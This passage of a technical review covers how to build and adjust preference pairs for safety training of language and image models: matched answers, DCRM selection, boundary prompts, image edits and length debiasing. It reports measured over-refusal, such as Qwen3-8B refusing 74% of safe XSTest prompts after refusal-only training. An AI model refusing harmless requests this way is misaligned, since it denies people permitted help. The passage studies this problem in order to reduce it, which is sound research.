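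Yuan and colleagues averaged these helpfulness scores over safe answers only. If one model answers the hardest prompts unsafely, those prompts drop out of its average but may stay in the other's. The distortion is probably small, since the two models were about equally safe and human reviewers favored the same model in side-by-side comparisons that weren't limited to safe answers.

Changing the weights on safety and helpfulness cannot recover the avoidable part if the pairs lack good safe answers. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider pairs with a separate label for each objective, and show that the expected DPO gradient for objective k is

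(q − p_k) × h

Here q is the probability that the model currently prefers the first answer, p_k is the estimated probability that objective k favours it, and h is a direction in the space of the model's weights. Because h is the same for every objective, the safety and helpfulness labels push the model in opposite directions along h when the pair consists of a curt refusal and a detailed, unsafe answer. If q is ½ and both labels are certain, the pushes are equal and cancel. Weighting the objectives differently can make one push stronger, but the pair still contains no safe, detailed answer.

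Discarding every pair on which the objectives disagree is not a good solution either. Vu and colleagues found that this can remove useful information and make the trained model worse. Pairs with a real conflict show how people weigh safety against helpfulness, and a model trained without them has no examples of that tradeoff to learn from.

Reward models also show some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that models trained on both objectives often did worse than models trained on only one. Yet the harmlessness-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one on several demanding tests of helpfulness, including factuality and precise instruction-following. The tension therefore varies, and the results don't show how much of it comes from real conflicts and how much from low-quality safe answers in the data.

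*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this approach. Plaut used DPO to train four open models on simulated tool-use tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Across all the training set-ups, models that gained safety lost helpfulness in proportion, with results close to a single line (R² = 0.77). Yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), which even included strategies that did well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options instead of acting. Training on the average of the two scores only moved the models to another point on the line.

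The way Plaut chose pairs may explain part of this last result. Both scores run from 0 to 3, and the average of the chosen output's two scores had to be at least 2 points higher than the rejected output's. That means a total lead of at least 4 points, of which either score can contribute at most 3, so the chosen output was always at least one point better on both safety and helpfulness. A model could therefore fit every label by learning only safety or only helpfulness. Plaut did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the rest of the line. Including good examples in a dataset thus doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them.

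### What the labels can reveal

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) discusses three conditions for learning about causes from observational data: exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt these to preference data and add a fourth, because the same pair of answers rarely appears twice.

1. Consistency: the recorded label is the one that the labeller would give to that prompt and those two answers. A bug that swaps the answers on the screen would break this.
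2. No unobserved confounding: nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a labeller sees and what that labeller prefers. Assigning prompts at random secures this, but letting people write their own prompts does not.
3. Latent sufficiency: a limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects preferences.
4. Overlap: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

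If all four conditions hold, the expected label for a new pair equals the average label of observed pairs with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the conditions guarantee this result but are not strictly necessary for it. The sufficiency condition is hard to verify, since no one can list every feature that matters. Developers have more control over overlap, because they can write or generate the missing combinations of features.

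Statistical corrections such as weighting and stratification also depend on overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests that some of its length-controlled win rates may be inaccurate because the answers did not cover enough different lengths. It proposes prompting the models for shorter or longer answers.

### Two experiments on overlap

Shrinking overlap explains the loss of accuracy in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with UltraFeedback. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the labelling formula put a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on instruction-following. If one answer is better on both features, any positive weights rank it first, so only pairs in which the features disagree can reveal the weights. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

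½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

The table compares this theoretical share with the measured accuracy.

| Correlation in training | Pairs in which the features disagree, in theory | Accuracy on new pairs like the training data | Accuracy on pairs in which the features disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

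At a correlation of 0.9, about 2,150 of the 15,000 pairs would still be informative, so the models could still learn the right weights, but they have much less to learn them from. Part of the difference between the last two columns does not come from training. Even without any correlation, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on pairs where the features disagree, probably because opposing differences partly cancel and make the choice closer. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 9.8 points.

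The other experiment concerns a common cause, the labeller's objective, which in HH-RLHF also determined the kind of prompt. The dataset therefore has no helpfulness labels for answers to provocations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version extended with synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They varied the share of training pairs in which the objective matched the prompt type from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%, where the two are unrelated.

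They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 pairs each. The base model receives the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computes one shared representation of the text and then a separate score for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and trains the representation to make that prediction fail. This makes the representation less likely to encode the prompt type, which reveals the objective whenever the two are correlated. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a provocation judged for helpfulness.

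| Training pairs with matching objective and prompt type | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched examples, all three models scored below 55%, where chance is 50%, and the adversarial model did worst. Its method needs at least a few mismatched examples to identify which features still matter when the objective changes. The adversarial model beat the base model by three points when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and by 4.6 points at 20%.

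More overlap helped every model. The first 3,000 mismatched pairs raised the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half of its total gain of 10.2 points. Its accuracy on matched cases fell only slightly over the whole range, from 68.4% to 66.3%. The extra labels were synthetic, so the exact gains may differ with human labellers. Still, a developer with a limited budget would probably do well to have some harmful prompts judged for helpfulness too before investing in a more elaborate model.

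## Building matched pairs

After deciding which features to hold fixed, a developer then produces pairs whose two answers match on those features. In the earlier worked example, the safer answer was shorter in 80% of pairs, and training gave length a weight of −1.39. If the two answers in every pair are the same length, the length weight stays at 0 and the safety weight still reaches 1.73. The model then learns no preference for the shorter of two equally safe answers.

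Exact matching does not change the length weight, so a reference model that already favoured short answers will go on favouring them. If the safer answer is shorter in half the pairs and longer in the other half, the length weight is also 0, because ln(50/50) = 0, and training on these pairs moves the weight back towards 0 if it drifts. This balance is often more practical than exact matching, because it lets a safe answer be shorter where safety requires it.

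Developers can draw both outputs from one model, select close pairs from a larger pool, or edit one output into the other.

| Method | Main cost | What can stay unmatched | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw both from one model | Several samples per prompt, and a way to label them | Habits that go with safety in that model's own writing, such as short refusals | Repeat the audit's counts and its surface classifier on the new pairs |
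| Select close pairs | A larger pool, and the loss of prompts with no close pair | Any feature that the distance measure ignores | Compare features that played no part in the selection, and compare the kept prompts with the dropped ones |
| Edit one output | An editor, and a review of each edit | Traces of the editor, which appear on one side only | Train a classifier to spot edited outputs, and have people read a sample |

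### Two answers from one model

Sampling both answers from one model removes the differences in vocabulary and formatting that come from using two sources. *More is Less* compares this method with six others. The researchers used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and first fine-tuned each one on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then made preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in each of the seven ways and trained every model with DPO on each version.

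For the test, every trained model responded to the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decides the label | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dataset's chosen answer | The model's own | Source | 0.64 | 0.57 |
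| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Source | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | Source | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best from six models | Worst from six models | Reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | Reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The dataset's chosen answer | The dataset's rejected answer | Human labellers | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | Reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 |

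Pairs made entirely from a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success in all six models. The same pattern appeared with 10,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.58 on five tests of knowledge and reasoning whether the chosen answers came from GPT-4o or from the model itself. However, these scores come from separate models that the team trained on UltraFeedback prompts. They suggest that the source of the answers matters little for general data, but they don't show whether the safety-trained models kept their abilities.

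The seven versions differ in more than the source of the answers. In the three worst, the label depends only on the source, not on which answer is safer, so a model can fit every label by learning to rate its own writing lower. After 50,000 safety examples, a model's own answer may often be safe already, in which case the model learns little about safety from the pair.

Some comparisons in the table come closer to isolating the source. The human-labelled pairs and the pairs in the top row have the same chosen answers, but the top row replaces the dataset's rejected answers with the model's own. This change raised attack success by 27 to 37 percentage points in every model, although it also replaced human judgments with a fixed rule.

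A better comparison is between the one-model pairs and the six-model pool, because a reward model labelled both. Attack success was 2 to 29 points lower with the one-model pairs. But a model may learn more easily from its own text for reasons unrelated to matching. Pairs from a single outside model would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of matching, but the study did not include them.

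The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. A simpler test counts an attack as successful when the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. On that test, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 0.64 when it was trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses and 0.66 with its own. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the rates were 0.53 and 0.10. The model trained on its own answers apparently learned to avoid harmful content without using standard refusal phrases more often.

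Drawing both answers in a pair from one model doesn't remove a link between safety and style in that model's own writing. If nearly all its safe answers are one-line refusals, safety will still correlate with brevity. The developer can ask the model for fuller safe answers and then check the lengths again. If a reward model labels the pairs, it can also reintroduce the link by scoring answers higher for being long or short.

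Some prompts give no usable pair because the model always refuses them or never does. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured a related problem when they instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests and kept only the answers that a classifier recognised as refusals. After one attempt, 19.88% of the prompts had no usable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.20%. Retrying takes more computation than discarding the failed prompts, but those may be the prompts on which the model most needs training.

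The same team also compared fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on outside answers to harmless requests with fine-tuning it on its own answers. In one training set-up, using the model's own answers cut its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere. The training used single answers, not preference pairs. The model's own answers had also passed a check for refusals that the outside answers had not, so the source was not the only difference.

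### Three controls with little effect

*More is Less* also looked for the surface difference responsible for the poor results. The starting pairs each contained the dataset's chosen answer and the model's own answer. With these pairs, attack success was 0.51, the value for Llama-2-7B in the main results. Equalising the average length of chosen and rejected answers brought it to 0.49. Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, brought it to 0.60. Keeping only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt brought it to 0.53.

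*More is Less* infers that subtler, hidden factors are at work. They may be, but these controls are too weak to rule out length.

Chosen and rejected answers can have the same average length even when their lengths differ within pairs. In the audit example with a mean difference of zero, the chosen answer was shorter in 80% of pairs. Trained on these pairs, a model that scores answers in proportion to their word count would learn a length weight of zero, but one that uses only which answer is shorter would still learn a weight of −1.39. To match length, the researchers would have had to compare the two answers within each pair.

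Each control also left the main link in place, because every chosen answer still came from the dataset and every rejected answer from the model. Vocabulary, tone and sentence structure could still identify the source, and removing one of several cues that carry the same information may change very little. The relevance filter could also have discarded useful pairs. If GPT-4 gives refusals a low relevance score, requiring equal scores removes many pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies.

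A test of 100 prompts is also too small to measure modest effects. At a success rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for one model and about 7 for the difference between two, if we treat the results as independent. A 95% interval for the effect of length control runs from about 16 points better to about 12 points worse. The 9-point rise after the formatting change could also be due to chance.

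The main result still holds after this calculation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between 0.56 and 0.16 is more than six standard errors, although this figure leaves out any variation between training runs. For Llama-2-7B, equalising mean length clearly did not close the 41-point gap between these pairs and the one-model pairs, but the test cannot rule out that length accounts for ten points of it.

### How far apart the answers should be

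To find out why the loss on mixed pairs fell so quickly, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own answers close to 0. For the one-model pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

*More is Less* then plots the classifier's loss against attack success for its models and datasets. Attack success was lowest when the loss was moderate, which the paper calls a "sweet spot." If the answers are very easy to tell apart, a model can learn a superficial cue. If they are very hard to tell apart, they may hardly differ in safety, or the labels may contradict one another.

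This explanation is plausible, but a classifier of this kind doesn't distinguish style from safety. Pairs that differed sharply in safety and in nothing else would also be easy to separate, and they would be excellent training data. The plot contains only about seven datasets per model, and the researchers never varied separability by itself.

### Selecting pairs with DCRM

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, offer a measure that treats the wanted difference and the total difference separately. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

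DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference between the two answers' scores from a reward model, and it stands for the difference that training should teach. The token edit distance, e, is the minimum number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The term p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two answers. The 1 keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

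Suppose one candidate pair has a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 200. Its DCRM is about 0.010/701, or 0.000014. Another pair has a margin of 0.03, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 60. Its DCRM is about 0.0075/361, or 0.000021, so the method selects the second pair despite its smaller margin.

Huang and Goyal sampled five answers per prompt and chose the pair with the highest DCRM, whereas the usual method pairs the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

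| Model and source of answers | Before training | Usual selection | Highest DCRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, its own answers | 12.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, answers from Mistral | 12.6% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, its own answers | 14.2% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, answers from Mistral | 14.2% | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Llama-2-7B gained nothing with its own answers, probably because they were already similar to one another.

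Closeness alone is a poor basis for selecting pairs. When the researchers dropped the reward margin from the formula and selected Llama-2-7B's pairs by distance only, the model's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Most of the benefit of training disappeared because pairs selected only for similarity are also similar in quality. This is more direct evidence than the separability plot that two answers can be too similar.

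Their data also help show whether the harm comes from mixing sources or from labelling by source. They paired one answer from Gemma with one from Mistral and labelled the same pairs in two ways. Llama-3.2-1B reached a win rate of 20.0% with labels from a reward model, but only 10.3%, below its level before training, when the Gemma answer was always the chosen one. For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 14.1% against 13.3%.

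The text was identical in both versions, so only the labels can explain the gap. About 30% of the labels changed, which made the source perfectly predict the label and also made some labels worse. In *More is Less*, the three worst methods have the same weakness.

These results may not carry over to safety, because all the training and testing concerned general chat. A safety version would need a reward margin for safety, since a general reward model might score a dangerous but detailed answer higher than a safe one. Edit distance would also count the removal of dangerous steps as an unwanted difference, and it may favour short pairs, because two short answers can never be many edits apart. A developer should therefore check that selection has not removed the long answers or the prompts with the most dangerous detail.

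### Editing one answer into the other

Editing one answer to make the other gives the closest match. For the fireworks prompt, an editor could take the detailed, unsafe answer, delete the currents and resistances, add advice to request those figures from the manufacturer, and leave every other word unchanged. The edited answer becomes the chosen one and the original the rejected one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* builds pairs by having a stronger language model revise a weaker model's answer. Huang and Goyal object that such methods require a stronger model. A general instruction to improve an answer also changes correctness, tone and organisation together. For safety pairs, the instruction has to specify the dangerous material and restrict edits to it.

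A reviewer can compare the two texts to find the sentences the editor changed and check whether each change was necessary for safety. The edited answer will still carry some of the editor's habits, such as a favourite transition or a softer tone, so a model could learn to prefer edited text. Having the same editor rewrite both answers would put those habits in both.

### Matching harmful and harmless requests

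Even when the two answers in a pair are matched, a model can learn to refuse prompts that contain a harmless phrase. To prevent this, a developer also needs pairs of similar prompts that call for different behaviour.

López-Ávila and colleagues built such boundary pairs for political persuasion. They imagined a deployment where the model should refuse to write propaganda but should answer factual questions about the same political topics. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt is a request to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

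In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B was trained only on refusals of harmful political requests, and it then refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. The researchers therefore added about 5,000 harmless twins to another version of the training data. On these prompts, the training kept the model's predictions close to the original model's.

They tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones, so it answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the additional answers to harmful prompts could do.

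In a similar test on a second model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason, refusals of the harmless twins fell from 82% to 29%. Changing the random seed moved this measure by at most 6.5 points in the runs the team compared, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The published examples suggest that the twins differ in grammar as well as intent. The harmless ones are questions, and the harmful ones are commands that begin with words such as "Advocate" and "Write." A model could learn to answer questions and refuse commands. The new test pairs come from the same generator, so a model that used this shortcut would score well on them too. A developer could check whether the first few words of a prompt predict whether it is harmful and, if they do, add harmless commands and harmful questions.

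The effect also did not extend to XSTest. When the researchers added twins to training data that already contained general harmless examples, Qwen3-8B still refused 13.2% of safe XSTest prompts. The model may have learned a grammatical cue, but it could equally have learned a real political boundary that does not apply to XSTest's subjects. Developers therefore need boundary pairs for each topic where they want precise behaviour.

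### Image pairs from rewritten prompts

Preference training for images works much as it does for text. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps, so its prediction error can take the place of an output's probability. Let E be the model's error when it predicts the noise that someone has added to a picture, and let E_ref be the reference model's error. The loss for a pair is

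−log σ( β [ (E_ref(safe) − E(safe)) − (E_ref(unsafe) − E(unsafe)) ] )

Training reduces the error on the safe picture and increases it on the unsafe one, relative to the reference model. If the safe pictures are also blurrier or brighter, the model can learn to make blurrier or brighter pictures too.

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known by its earlier name, SafetyDPO, pairs pictures by rewriting prompts. A language model writes an unsafe caption for one of 723 harmful concepts, then rewrites it as a safe caption. The image model being trained generates a picture for each. The dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 prompt pairs, of which 15,690 are used for training.

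The training uses each pair of pictures twice, once with the unsafe caption as the prompt and once with the safe caption. The safe picture is the chosen one both times. Training with the safe caption is meant to preserve ordinary image generation. Without it, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 0.07 to 0.16 and image quality fell.

The table gives the scores before and after training. The unsafe pictures score is the share of pictures from CoProV2's unsafe test prompts that automatic classifiers flagged. The other scores come from 3,000 ordinary captions. FID measures the statistical distance between the generated pictures and real photographs, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its caption, so higher is better.

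| Image model | Unsafe pictures | FID | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 → 0.12 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 0.49 → 0.09 | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

Both fidelity scores worsened in all three models, and SDXL had the largest rise in FID.

Using one image model keeps the general drawing style the same on both sides of a pair, but much else can change. The rewriting instruction is to produce a "very positive" statement, which is allowed to mean the opposite of the original, so the safe pictures may be more cheerful as well as less harmful. The model also draws the two pictures separately, from different captions, so pose, background and lighting can differ.

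A developer could test this by training a classifier on colour, brightness and facial expression alone. The paired pictures are public, and *SPOT* (2026), which presents a way to make image generation safer without retraining, took 1,000 unsafe examples from them.

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a stricter rewriting instruction for their dataset, Sage. Under this instruction, GPT-4.1-mini must replace the harmful object or action with a neutral one and keep the background and artistic style identical. Sage contains 44,100 preference pairs and covers 1,000 simulated users with different tolerances, so the unsafe picture can be the preferred one for a tolerant user.

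Three experts judged whether the unsafe picture in each of 300 samples showed the harmful concept, and whether the rewritten prompt removed it while keeping the context. They largely agreed with one another (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They didn't measure how closely the two pictures matched in layout or quality.

An outside model, FLUX.1-dev, generated both pictures in each Sage pair. The two pictures therefore share a source, but they are not typical of what the models trained on them generate. Lei and colleagues retrained SafetyDPO on Sage and compared it with their own method, which adjusts the model to a user's profile. In the table below, the aesthetic score is an automatic estimate of visual appeal, and the last column is the share of pictures generated from Sage's prompts that were unsafe.

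| SDXL version | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Unsafe pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 5.90 | 36.04 | 0.580 |
| SafetyDPO, retrained on Sage | 5.37 | 36.13 | 0.465 |
| Personalised method, most permissive user | 6.05 | 36.36 | 0.390 |
| Personalised method, most restrictive user | 5.51 | 34.30 | 0.096 |

Fidelity varied widely even though every version after the first was trained on the same dataset. A fidelity score therefore depends on the training method as well as the pairs, so a drop does not by itself prove that the pairs were badly matched.

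SafetyDPO also improved safety much less here than in its original tests. On CoProV2's prompts, it reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of unsafe pictures from 0.43 to 0.36, compared with 0.51 to 0.07 in the original paper. Training on another model's pictures may be part of the reason, as it seemed to be for text. The two papers' results cannot show whether it is, because the original tests used prompts of the same kind as the training data, and Sage includes pairs that favour the unsafe picture.

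### Direct edits to images

Editing the unsafe picture should preserve more of it than drawing a new one. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing unsafe images, each with a written explanation of what makes it unsafe. GPT-4o turns the explanation into a short editing instruction, and the image editor FLUX Kontext carries it out. GPT-4o then checks the edit by answering roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. In one case, this check rejected an edit that had needlessly altered a flag.

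Only about 22% of the edits passed both stages of review. The automatic check rejected 72%, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. The process produced 1,510 pairs and took about three days on four high-end graphics processors.

The team edited pictures only from unsafe to safe. They found that this gave more realistic results, because removing one harmful detail is usually enough to make a picture safe. But only the safe pictures were edited, so faint traces of editing could predict the label perfectly. A developer could balance these traces by having the editor make a harmless change to each unsafe picture as well.

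Helbling and colleagues used their pairs to test and train safety classifiers, not image generators, so they report no fidelity score for a generator trained on edited pairs. Existing vision-language models were less accurate on the edited pairs than on ordinary images. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, was 63.1% on the pairs and 68.1% on the ordinary set.

### Matched against unmatched images

For classifiers, the *SafetyPairs* experiments come close to a direct comparison. The researchers trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, with or without edited safe versions of the unsafe images. Adding the edited versions improved accuracy on ordinary images the classifiers had not seen. Those test images had no matching pattern of editing traces, so the classifiers had probably learned something about safety. Part of the gain may come from having more training images.

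The nearest comparison for image generators is in *AlignGuard*, where Liu and colleagues kept the unsafe image as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The alternatives included a plain black image, which is the visual equivalent of a curt refusal, and the unsafe image with a warning sign over it.

| Chosen picture | Unsafe pictures | FID | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
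| Warning sign over the unsafe picture | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Safe picture from the rewritten prompt | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black image did worst on all three measures, which fits the idea that a model learns low fidelity from low-fidelity safe examples. The other two are harder to compare. The warning-sign version preserved fidelity slightly better, and its chosen picture kept more of the original scene, but the sign may have left harmful content visible.

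The difference between 0.07 and 0.16 may also be unreliable. In another experiment, the same team trained on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, and the shares of unsafe pictures were 0.10, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.07. More data should not make a model less safe and then suddenly safer, so some of this variation may be chance.

None of these three image projects compared a generator trained on well-matched pairs with one trained on loosely matched pairs of equal quality. A direct test would build two training sets from the same unsafe pictures, pairing each picture with a safe version of the same scene in one set and with a safe picture of a different scene, from the same image model, in the other. If the prompts, number of pairs and training method were also the same, any difference in safety or fidelity beyond the variation between runs would come from the matching.

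## Adjusting pairs already collected, with length as the test case

Many developers already have large preference datasets in which nobody controlled length, tone or source. They can adjust these data by stratification, weighting or regression, as statisticians do when they cannot run an experiment. Length is the best-studied test case because it is easy to count and many reward models strongly favour longer answers.

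### One thousand votes

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains a safer and a less safe answer, and annotators cast one overall vote per pair.

| | Pairs | Safer answer wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer answer is shorter | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Safer answer is longer | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 66% |

To stratify, a developer computes the win rate in each stratum, then averages the rates using weights chosen in advance. The crude rate of 66% weights the two strata at 80% and 20%, their shares of the collected pairs. Equal weights give 75%, the rate to expect if the safer answer were shorter in only half the pairs.

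The gap suggests that annotators like longer answers and that the safer answer lost votes because it was usually the shorter one. But the 200 longer safe answers may also be better in other ways, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them, and stratifying by length alone would not remove that difference. If the safe answers are short only because they leave out dangerous steps, the 66% partly reflects a real drawback of safety and may be the figure the developer wants.

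### Weighting and the price of poor overlap

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same 75% without splitting the data. Each pair counts in inverse proportion to how common its length order is:

weight = 0.5 / share of pairs with that length order

The 800 common pairs get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the 200 rare ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group counts as 500 pairs. A developer can multiply each pair's training loss by its weight.

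Weighting is more practical than stratification when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 strata, more than there are pairs in the example. To weight pairs, a developer can train a classifier to estimate how likely the safer answer is to be shorter, given the prompt type and source models, and divide by that probability.

The price is precision, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the result. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

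(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The weighted dataset is about as informative as 640 equally weighted pairs. If the split were 990 to 10, the weights would be about 0.505 and 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. Changing one vote among the ten rare pairs would then move the adjusted rate by five percentage points. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the imbalance in place. If no pair has a longer safe answer, weighting cannot correct the imbalance, and the developer has to collect or write new pairs.

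### Regression adjustment

Regression estimates the effect of length and then removes it. For pairs, the simplest version is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × safety difference + b × length difference)

The model has no constant term because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary, and swapping the two must turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.4. If each difference in the example is coded as +1 or −1, the 60% rate means a − b = 0.41 and the 90% rate means a + b = 2.20, so a is 1.30 and b is 0.90. With the length difference set to zero, the safer answer's win rate is σ(1.30), or 79%.

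The 79% is a prediction for answers of equal length, whereas the 75% is an average over pairs in which one answer is longer. The dataset contains no equal-length pairs, so the prediction relies on the formula being right.

The AlpacaEval correction described earlier works this way. For a tested model m, a baseline model b and an instruction x, Dubois and colleagues fit

P(m preferred to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x )

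θ is a model's general quality, φ is the effect of length, γ_x is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for each model. Dividing the length differences by their standard deviation, s, puts them on a common scale. The tanh curve flattens out, so going from very long to extremely long adds little to the length term.

After fitting the formula, the researchers dropped the length term and averaged the predictions over the benchmark's 805 instructions. The win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in the comparison, that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

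### What a trained model learns from adjusted pairs

A better estimate of a win rate does not guarantee a better model. A DPO model that scores answers by safety and length would learn the same coefficients from the 1,000 votes as the regression, 1.30 for safety and 0.90 for length. It would therefore prefer the longer of two equally safe answers 71% of the time. Weighting the pairs by stratum would not change this, because it multiplies the wins and losses within each stratum by the same factor and leaves the win rates at 60% and 90%.

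Counting how often the chosen answer is shorter would not reveal the problem either. The chosen answer is shorter in 500 pairs (480 in which the safer answer won and 20 in which it lost) and longer in the other 500, because the annotators' preference for longer answers and the shortness of the safe answers cancel exactly.

Weighting works in the earlier worked example, where labellers cared only about safety, the model misjudged safety in 15% of pairs, and 80% of the safer answers were shorter. Pairs won by the shorter answer get a weight of 0.625, and pairs won by the longer answer get 2.5. The answer that looks safer to the model then wins by 42.5 to 7.5, whether it is shorter or longer. The model's weight on safety stays at 1.73, and its weight on length goes from −1.39 to zero.

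The right correction therefore depends on where the link comes from. If safe answers happened to be short, weighting can remove the link. If annotators like long answers, training has to account for that preference separately so that the model doesn't learn it.

### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought wide attention to length by stratifying the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It sorted a model's answers from before and after RLHF into 20-token length bins, measured the rise in reward within each bin, and averaged those rises, weighted by bin size. The rest of the total gain in reward came from writing longer answers.

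They used Llama-7B and three datasets about helpfulness: WebGPT's human-labelled answers to general questions, upvoted answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD's synthetic dialogues. For the win rates below, language models that simulate annotators compared each method with the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
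| Share of the reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight ordinary answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers kept the trained model closer to its starting point, which gave more overlap in length, the share rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from length.

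The bottom two rows are some evidence that the improvement is real. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers was longer on average than an answer from the model trained on length alone, yet it won less often, which the judges' preference for longer answers cannot explain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for length but held near its starting point has to write more descriptive answers, because repetition alone would take it too far from that point.

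They also tried to remove the bias from the data. They grouped pairs by length difference, in bins of ten tokens, and discarded pairs from each bin until the longer and shorter answers won equally often. The table shows the effect on the reward model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pairs won by the longer answer, before balancing | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
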